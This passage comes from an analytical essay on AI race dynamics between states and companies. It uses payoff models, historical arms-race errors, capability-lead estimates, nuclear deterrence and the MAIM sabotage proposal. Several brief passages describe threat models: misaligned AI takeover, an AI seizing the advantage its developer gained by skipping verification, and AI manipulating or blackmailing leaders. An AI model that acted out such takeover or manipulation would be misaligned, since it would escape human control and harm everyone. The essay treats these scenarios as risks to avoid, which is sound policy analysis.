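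Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back together with its rival than race alone. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (Under the usual convention their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice in every case, but their text rules that reading out.)

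If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. A state should therefore race only if it thinks its rival is more than about 89 per cent likely to race, whereas the threshold in RAND's trust dilemma was 20 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the result depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint, which they made up. If the value were 3, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

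They also describe a case in which a state does race. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of a fatal loss of control. They also think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider just as bad as losing control themselves. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, but it would stop if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent.

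Such inspections are hard to arrange. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble inspecting superintelligence projects, because these would need the very largest data centres, which are easy to spot and separate from most civilian AI. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or manage with much less computing power. It would also be harder if the companies building the most advanced systems used the same data centres to serve ordinary customers.

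### Why even the winner might lose

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing serves nobody, including the country most likely to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI first.

Alignment prevents only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, a takeover by a misaligned system. Advocates of racing often treat alignment as the last obstacle to the benefits of winning, but the winner would still face the other four risks. People could misuse an obedient system, a frightened rival could start a war, rapid change could make one institution after another break down, or societies could hand decisions over to AI bit by bit until they could no longer take them back. Some of these dangers might not appear until years after the winner's victory.

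Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it survivable. Much of that research tests whether a system is too dangerous to develop further, and such tests are of little use to a developer that won't stop. Researchers do need advanced systems to study and can use them as assistants, as advocates of racing point out, but if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation before the next one replaces it.

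Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table gives one country's payoff:

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The advocates' view** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **After adding the risks of racing** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **After doubting that a lead would be decisive** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
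| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers in the table are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they still show which steps in the argument matter. Adding the risks makes a race worse for everyone but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone still beats mutual restraint. Racing remains the best choice whatever the rival does until the prize is given a lower value, and the benefits of cooperation then turn the game into a trust dilemma. The table could give the risks more weight, since a country that races alone can also lose control of its system, which should arguably lower that payoff too.

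In every row, a country does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, partly because extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. They think such certainty is unrealistic. When they wrote in 2025, governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers were publishing their models. A country that started racing in those conditions because it feared its rival would race might provoke the rival into doing so.

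Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, which could buy time for safety work. But if AI projects became too secure to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence would be worth the risk.

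### When a pause serves both states

In May 2026 Dung and six colleagues published a model that shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state preferred to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, two states each choose whether to race or pause:

- Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0, losing costs nothing, and if *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
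- A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. *C* can be greater than 1, so a state can fear extinction far more than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues did not allow this, since in their model a disaster was never worse than the victory of a bitter enemy.
- If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it paused, there is none.

The chance of winning depends on a state's lead and on *σ*, which measures how uncertain the technology is. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its lead. If the two states are equally capable and *σ* is 0.1, the racing state wins 82 per cent of the time.

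Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is still better when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
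|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1** | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| ***W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Both states race below the first threshold, face a trust dilemma between the first and second, and pause above the second. A smaller prize makes restraint easier, and so does greater uncertainty, because it makes a state that cuts corners less sure of winning.

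For example, let *W* be 1, *σ* be 0.1 and *C* be 5. State A's expected payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **A races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

State A should race only if it thinks state B is more than about 80 per cent likely to race. Moderate trust would be enough to keep both states from racing.

The formulas also give some support to people who want a lead. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2, with *W* and *σ* unchanged, so that it wins 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, if *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard prefers to pause if the leader does and *C* is above about 3.6. Above 3.6, then, both pause even if they distrust each other, whereas two equal states would need a *C* of 8.9. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

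When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, and its system is perfectly safe. This is not quite what most people mean by a moratorium. The model therefore shows that careful development can be better for a state than rushed development, but not that a state would accept a ban with no winner and no certain end. It also doesn't show how long it would take to make a system safe.

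*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that people increasingly see the cost of losing control as high. It cites a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity. It also cites the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But people may be worried about how likely a disaster is, not how bad it would be. Most of the government measures it cites date from 2023 and 2024, before the White House began calling for "unchallenged" dominance. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and has called for a ban on superintelligence.

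### Races that began with a mistake

A state can misjudge its rival as well as the technology. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes several weapons programmes that governments began or enlarged because they were wrong about what the other side was doing.

Fear of a German atomic bomb led refugee physicists such as Szilard to press for an American one. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. In 1944, the United States spent 0.4 per cent of its GDP on the Manhattan Project.

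Late that year Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and resigned. Belfield says that Rotblat was the only scientist to do so, and that he kept his reasons quiet under threat of deportation.

Americans who believed in the missile gap were wrong about Soviet intentions as well as missile numbers. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the problem for years, saw the 1961 estimate that disproved the gap. He realized that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles since its first test but had chosen not to, so its leaders were probably not seeking the ability to disarm the United States. Officials classified the estimate above top secret, and the American build-up continued.

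During the "bomber gap", a few years before the missile gap, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only about 30 of the M-4 bombers that had caused the alarm. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon had closed the American programme, but the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

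These cases don't show that governments usually exaggerate a threat. Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had mostly chosen examples that suited his argument, and that preparing for a Nazi bomb was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. Belfield largely agreed, and said he meant the stories as a warning, not a general pattern. He also mentions a case in which American officials underestimated a rival. They expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

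AI may be especially easy to misjudge. AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a state can fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something that may not be possible.

The evidence on whether China is racing towards superintelligence is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, finds that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were. Nor does it find the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has even allowed some sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip, which would be surprising if it believed it was racing for survival. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plan doesn't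 show what the Chinese state intends, but the state's public silence would also be consistent with a secret programme.

American technology companies have helped spread the belief in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they promote it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against safety regulation. The companies have an obvious interest in this belief, though that doesn't make it false. Officials in Washington took it seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who recalled that President Biden's senior staff privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning.

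### Why leaders might race anyway

Leaders who have heard all these arguments may still think the risk is small. In the moratorium model, if a rushed system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two equal states pause together when *C* is above 1.6. If the states put that chance at 5 per cent and expected the same gain in speed from racing, *C* would have to be above 6.8. Leaders who choose the lower estimate may be mistaken, but nobody can show them the true probability.

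Racers may also think that defeat would be as bad as death. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who applied the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control. In the moratorium model, if a catastrophe is no worse than total defeat, *C* is 0, and the risk from racing has to reach about 50 per cent before two equal states would rather pause together.

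A government may also want dominance for its own sake. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival, so in their argument a state gains little from racing against a rival that holds back. But a government that highly values ruling the world, or keeping its economic lead, has a motive to race even if it is reassured that its rival will hold back.

Leaders don't always act in their country's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* notes that an American administration is also trying to win the next election, at most four years away. It may get credit for an early success and leave office before the worst risks appear.

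Finally, leaders may expect their rival to race whatever they do. This is the hardest reply to answer, because Katzke and Futerman's payoffs and all four versions of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table then favour racing. But in the moratorium model, a state should pause even against an equal rival that is certain to race if it thinks a catastrophe such as human extinction is more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good (*C* > 8.9). A state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first with a safe system, and so of preventing the rival's gamble. If the rival were certain to finish first, pausing would achieve nothing.

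### What false beliefs mean for the Type-2a label

Bostrom defines Type-2a as requiring an incentive, but doesn't specify whether a mistaken belief in one counts. His nuclear example suggests that it does, since he allows that an attacker might only have believed it would survive. A strike would harm its victims just as much if the attacker had miscalculated.

Under Bostrom's coordination test, a disaster caused by false beliefs about a rival belongs in Type-2a, while one caused by a shared mistake about the technology is closer to Type-0.

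Better information can correct either mistake. Inspections can show a state that its rival is not racing, and safety tests can show both states how dangerous their systems are. Information helps much less when the incentive to race is real, because in a prisoner's dilemma like RAND's, both states race even though they know all the payoffs.

A state can share some useful information without a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the example of the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government could publish its alignment methods, which would also show that it did not want a race. Publishing them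 carries some risk, because the model by Stafford and colleagues implies that safer technology can tempt a state to deploy a system it would otherwise have avoided.

Information also has to arrive early to stop a race. The Manhattan Project and the American missile programme both continued after the fears behind them had proved false, because by then many people and institutions had a stake in them. And if the United States raced because it wrongly believed China was racing, and China then raced in response, the belief would become true and better information could no longer correct it.

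## Whether the first to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage

The incentive to race depends heavily on how much the winner would gain. In RAND's model, a smaller prize alone turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the value of being the only one to race, racing was no longer a dominant strategy.

The first developer of advanced AI would need a large lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would also have to turn that lead into power over nuclear-armed countries before they could stop it.

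### How large would the lead be?

The best American models are very close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by combining many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind at 166, tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

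Chinese models are further back. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend partly on release dates, because a model falls another day behind with each day after its release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November.

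The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more in a conflict than most other skills. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These figures are only indirect measures of the lead in a race. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Chinese companies may have private models too. Sacks estimates the American lead at six to nine months, which is somewhat longer than most of these gaps.

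Whether a few months is a lot depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and finds the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A follower that is *t* months behind on this trend therefore trails by a factor of

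2^(*t*/3.6).

With a lag of three months, the leader's model can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, for example, the follower's can do tasks of about 15 hours. With a lag of six to seven months, the leader's model can do tasks between 3.2 and 3.8 times as long.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation. It estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and it gets a ratio of 1.74 because it uses a slower doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. At METR's newer rate, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3, since a fixed lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster.

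### Why task length is a poor measure of power

A model that can do tasks 1.8 times as long does not make its owner 1.8 times as powerful, partly because equal ratios of task length do not always represent equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

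The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in each. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect the leader's and the follower's horizons alike, so the ratio between them is more reliable than either horizon.

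Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike governing or fighting a war. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

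The ratio also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies, which may matter more than the three months.

A model that is well behind the best can still do serious damage. In a test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A country whose AI can break into its rival's computers may be able to defend itself, or retaliate, without having the best model.

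### Would automated research widen the lead?

A lead of a few months would be much more valuable if AI systems could do AI research. Each generation of systems would then help to build the next one faster, and the first developer to reach this stage would start to widen its lead. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, mentions economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress into months.

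Suppose that a leader's AI makes its research ten times as fast, and that a follower three months behind gets no such help until its own AI is equally good. In those three months, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace. On METR's trend, the length of the tasks its AI can complete would grow about 300-fold instead of 1.8-fold. The follower would then speed up too and remain three months behind, but their systems would differ as much as systems built two and a half years apart do now.

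If AI only doubled the speed of research, the same three-month lag would give a factor of 3.2. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on AI speeding up research far more than that, and on research not getting harder so quickly that it cancels the gain.

Research at the leading companies seems to be speeding up. METR studied Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that progress on one set of benchmark scores had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. It thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but found no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers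 go faster. Outsiders trying to judge the size of a lead will often face this problem, since the best evidence is also useful to rivals.

AI does not yet seem able to take over research completely. Epoch tested whether six models could do its staff's jobs by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's verdict was "not yet". This is only indirect evidence about a company such as Anthropic, because Epoch studies AI and does not build it. The evaluations that METR's staff found useless are closer to AI research. Newsroom America adds that the training method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics is harder to apply to choices such as a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. AI could therefore speed up a company's research a good deal while people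 still have to choose its direction.

A follower also has some advantages over a leader. The leader has to pay for all the experiments that fail, while the follower can see which approaches worked. *Against racing to AGI* adds that more computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance than to catch up. A follower can also "distil" the leader's model by training its own model on that model's answers, or steal the leader's model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop the most determined government hackers. When they wrote in 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3.

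The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb with the help of Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked on the original, and tested its own four years after the first American test. In that time, the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or stop its bomb programme. AI companies could make their most useful systems harder to copy through distillation by keeping them private, but they would give up a lot of income.

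An extremely fast acceleration could also leave no country with an advantage, because it makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. If a country skipped verification to get ahead, the AI might hold the resulting advantage instead of the country.

### Could a lead defeat a nuclear-armed state?

Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison shows what a 20- or 30-year lead in military technology can do to a country without nuclear weapons, but a country with them can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. The United States, for example, can't safely invade North Korea, even though it has about 14 times as many people and a far bigger economy.

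James Fearon uses this example in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, where he argues in detail that AI will not change the situation. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal. Economic growth from AI would not remove the risk of nuclear war.

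To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that AI could do either.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of things could go wrong, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Suppose it has 1,000 independent steps, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that every step works is only 37 per cent. If AI raised the reliability of each step to 99.99 per cent, the chance of complete success would be 90 per cent. A leader deciding whether to attack would not know which figure was right, and might have to rely on the AI's own estimate even though nobody had verified the system.

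The other side can also make the task harder. It can build decoys or move its weapons to randomly chosen places that no amount of intelligence could predict. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines detectable throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems might work for a while, but the victim could repair the systems, and it could disconnect the most important ones from outside networks in advance.

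A perfect defence looks harder still. An attacker can use missiles that change direction unpredictably. It could also send a bomb into a port in an underwater drone, or smuggle one into the country before a war began. Fearon questions whether governments that can't keep out drugs could keep out small nuclear devices.

Someone who expects a decisive advantage can reply that all these defences take time. A country can't build new submarines or rearrange its command system in the three months in which its rival makes decades of progress. Second-strike forces may also be less secure than Fearon assumes, because Long and Green found that American intelligence was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. Fearon's conclusion is about "well-postured" forces, and some countries' forces may not fit that description.

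But the leader needs time as well. Even if an AI invented a better drone in an afternoon, the army would still need factories, materials and trained people, and would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. Fearon expects such delays to remain important because they involve large organizations with conflicting interests as well as hard technical problems. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, and this work suggests that countries are unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength will depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for countries to produce them suddenly.

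If industry is the bottleneck, AI could still help a leader that has much better factories or has already automated them. This route to power would be slower and more visible, which would give rivals a chance to respond.

The leader in an AI race might also get around a rival's nuclear weapons by using AI to manipulate or blackmail the rival's leaders. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that can control people's minds, but he thinks such an AI is fanciful. He also points out that if we assume AI could do anything physics permits, no policy makes sense, including a race, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

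He finds smaller gains more plausible. A country that could disable an opponent's military communications while protecting its own might win a conventional war, or seize territory that the other side would not risk nuclear war to keep. An American or Chinese government could value this advantage highly because it might change who controls Taiwan, even though it would not give anyone control of the world.

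The gap needed for a decisive advantage may be far bigger than the gaps between today's developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering the levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Mateusz gives the extreme case of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have Stone Age technology and violently reject visitors. No modern country has managed to impose its way of life on them by means it considers morally acceptable. The comparison is weak, as he partly concedes, because nobody has much to gain by trying. A government willing to kill people could easily conquer the island.

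Fearon's argument seems more reliable for the next few years than for a world with superintelligence. He relies on the difficulty of particular tasks, such as tracking many submarines at once, and a large enough acceleration might solve some of them. But to provide a decisive advantage, AI would have to solve nearly all of them, build the necessary equipment in secret and convince a government to risk its cities on the result.

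### Could rivals deny the prize?

Even if finishing first would be decisive, rivals might prevent anyone from finishing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It is meant to work as follows:

1. A state learns that a rival is trying to build superintelligence. It fears that the rival will use the system to dominate everyone, or will lose control of it.
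2. The state sabotages the project secretly, for example by tampering with the software that trains the AI.
3. If this fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles.
4. The rival can do the same to any project of the first state.
5. Both states know this, so neither expects to finish a project that the other finds intolerable, and neither has much reason to start one.

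Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotage would be cheaper for states, and less likely to fail, than alternatives such as spending heavily on a race. Sabotage would reduce the danger of both misaligned AI and conquest, because it would stop the project before anyone deployed the system.

The proposal resembles a secure second strike in making a bid for victory pointless, but it works quite differently.

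| | Secure second strike | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Destruction after an attack | Loss of an AI project before it succeeds |
| **What triggers it** | Nuclear explosions | A judgement about a rival's research |
| **What each side must protect** | Its own weapons | Its ability to sabotage the other side |
| **Who attacks first** | The state that breaks the peace | The state that enforces it |

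A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage has to be. Let *V* be what a state expects to gain by building superintelligence first, *m* the chance that sabotage stops it and *K* what the state loses if this happens. Compared with not trying, an attempt is worth (1 − *m*)*V* − *mK*. Sabotage therefore deters the state only if

*m* > *V*/(*V* + *K*).

If *V* is 100 and *K* is 25, sabotage has to work more than 80 per cent of the time. If the state thinks the prize is worth 1,000, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. So MAIM is hardest to maintain when states believe most strongly in a decisive advantage, which is also when they need it most. Threatening a wider war would raise *K*, so sabotage would not have to be as reliable, but the threat would be more dangerous to carry out.

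Detection is an obvious weakness. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, whereas an advance in AI may be a better algorithm that only a few people know about. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on spying and suggest AI-assisted inspections to make each side's work more visible. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but developers may not always need them.

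A state would also struggle to know when to attack. Attacking too early may start a conflict over an ordinary commercial project, but the superintelligence may already exist by the time the state has proof. Suppose a government needs six weeks to notice a breakthrough, confirm it and agree on a response. If research has become ten times as fast, its rival will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly 14 months. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore treats an attempt to hand AI research over to AI as the danger sign, which would come well before superintelligence. That gives states more time to act, but the sign is already hard to read. Companies automate their research gradually, and METR could not say exactly how much AI had contributed at a company that let METR's staff in.

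Any attack could also escalate, since a government might treat the destruction of its most important data centres as an act of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to say in advance how they would respond at each stage, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would help limit a conflict once it started, but the state enforcing the rule would still have to make the first attack on a nuclear power.

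Secret sabotage carries less risk of war, but it may not deter anyone. A state that thinks its training run failed because of a software fault will try again. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, points out that it is hard to threaten retaliation for attacks whose source may remain unknown. The saboteur could reveal itself to make its warning clear, but it would then lose the secrecy that made sabotage attractive.

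States that expect sabotage have a reason to hide their projects, guard them more heavily or hurry through the stage at which they are vulnerable, perhaps by cutting verification. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that burying data centres deep underground would add years to their construction, which is too long for a state in a hurry. This is reasonable for physical protection but less convincing for software, which AI might make much easier to defend.

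Finally, sabotage can delay dangerous AI but not permanently prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that better chips and algorithms would keep arriving even if states prevented large projects, so smaller projects would eventually become dangerous. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges and delayed the country's nuclear programme, but did not end it. A delay could still be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to verify AI systems or governments used it to negotiate.

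MAIM seems most useful for supporting an agreement that both states already want. A state would have less to lose by holding back if it knew it could stop a rival that cheated. If MAIM were used instead of an agreement, governments would have to judge secret research quickly and accurately, and a mistake could lead to war.

### Racing for an advantage that may not exist

A government can have reason to race for a decisive advantage even if it doubts that finishing first would bring one. In RAND's example, a country that accelerates alone gains 20 per cent of the difference in value between finishing first and finishing second. If that difference is certain to be 80, the gain is 16. Suppose instead that a government sees a 90 per cent chance that finishing first is worth nothing extra and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth 800. The average difference is still 80, so the expected gain is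 still 16. Fearon could therefore persuade this government that he is very probably right without changing its incentive to race. The same arithmetic applies to a small chance of extinction, and a government would be inconsistent if it counted a small chance of a large prize but ignored that risk.

A government that thinks the advantage is an illusion may still worry that its rival believes in it. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do. China's leaders might therefore attack American data centres in the mistaken belief that AI endangers their missiles. American leaders who understood this might hurry to finish first, or plan an attack of their own. Fearon thinks a government is unlikely to calmly plan a disarming nuclear strike because it believes in the advantage. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the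 other is about to strike.

Claims about how large the first-mover advantage would be can spread the fear of letting a rival go first. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute describes the advantage from AGI as so large that deterrence no longer works and states would rather launch an unsafe system than let a rival go first. The article warns against racing, and its logic is sound if the winner takes everything. But it also gives a reason to race to any reader who accepts that premise and distrusts the other side.

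Mateusz considers three possible outcomes if the United States raced for a decisive advantage that was out of reach. Progress might stall, leaving the country with some useful inventions. The United States and China might both build powerful military AI and end up in something like the Cold War, with proxy wars, displays of force and a risk that somebody would put an unreliable system in charge of nuclear weapons. Or the United States might finish clearly ahead, able to win a war with China but only with heavy losses. It would then have to decide what to do with a lead that was not enough to force China to submit.

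The AI itself could be just as dangerous even if building it first gave no decisive advantage. Mateusz points out that an AI might be able to devastate civilization without being able to put one country in charge of it. The racers would then have taken the full risk of deploying unverified AI for at most an ordinary lead.

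## Whether companies face the same incentive as states

Private companies are building the most advanced AI systems, and they mostly compete for customers and investors, not for the world domination that might tempt a government. Bostrom writes that the powerful actors in a Type-2a world are typically states, "perhaps alongside a few especially powerful non-state actors". His note on superintelligence mentions only a leading developer, which could be a company or a government project.

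A company has some reasons to be more cautious than a state. If it comes second, it loses sales but doesn't have to fear conquest, and it has to obey laws that a government can enforce. In theory, though, it also has less to lose from a catastrophe, because its shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares.

### What a company stands to lose

In the moratorium model by Dung and colleagues, two states could prefer to pause because extinction was far worse for them than defeat. For a company that cares only about profit, extinction is no worse than bankruptcy, because its shareholders lose their whole investment either way.

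This description is too harsh, because real companies are made up of people who want to stay alive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that lose only their future profits in a disaster, but adds that companies would find it easier to slow down if they also counted some of society's losses.

Smaller stakes don't necessarily make racing less tempting, because the choice depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) supposes that the winner of a commercial race gains a prize worth three times what each company has without it, so a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. In the earlier worked example with a 20 per cent risk, developer A valued its rival's success at 0.2. If that value were 0.25 instead, A would still do better by racing, whatever B did. An ordinary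 first-mover advantage can therefore be enough to start a dangerous race between companies.

### A race between three companies

Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 50 per cent goes to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research, and the period lasts 18 months.

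The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, if one hasn't happened already:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*)

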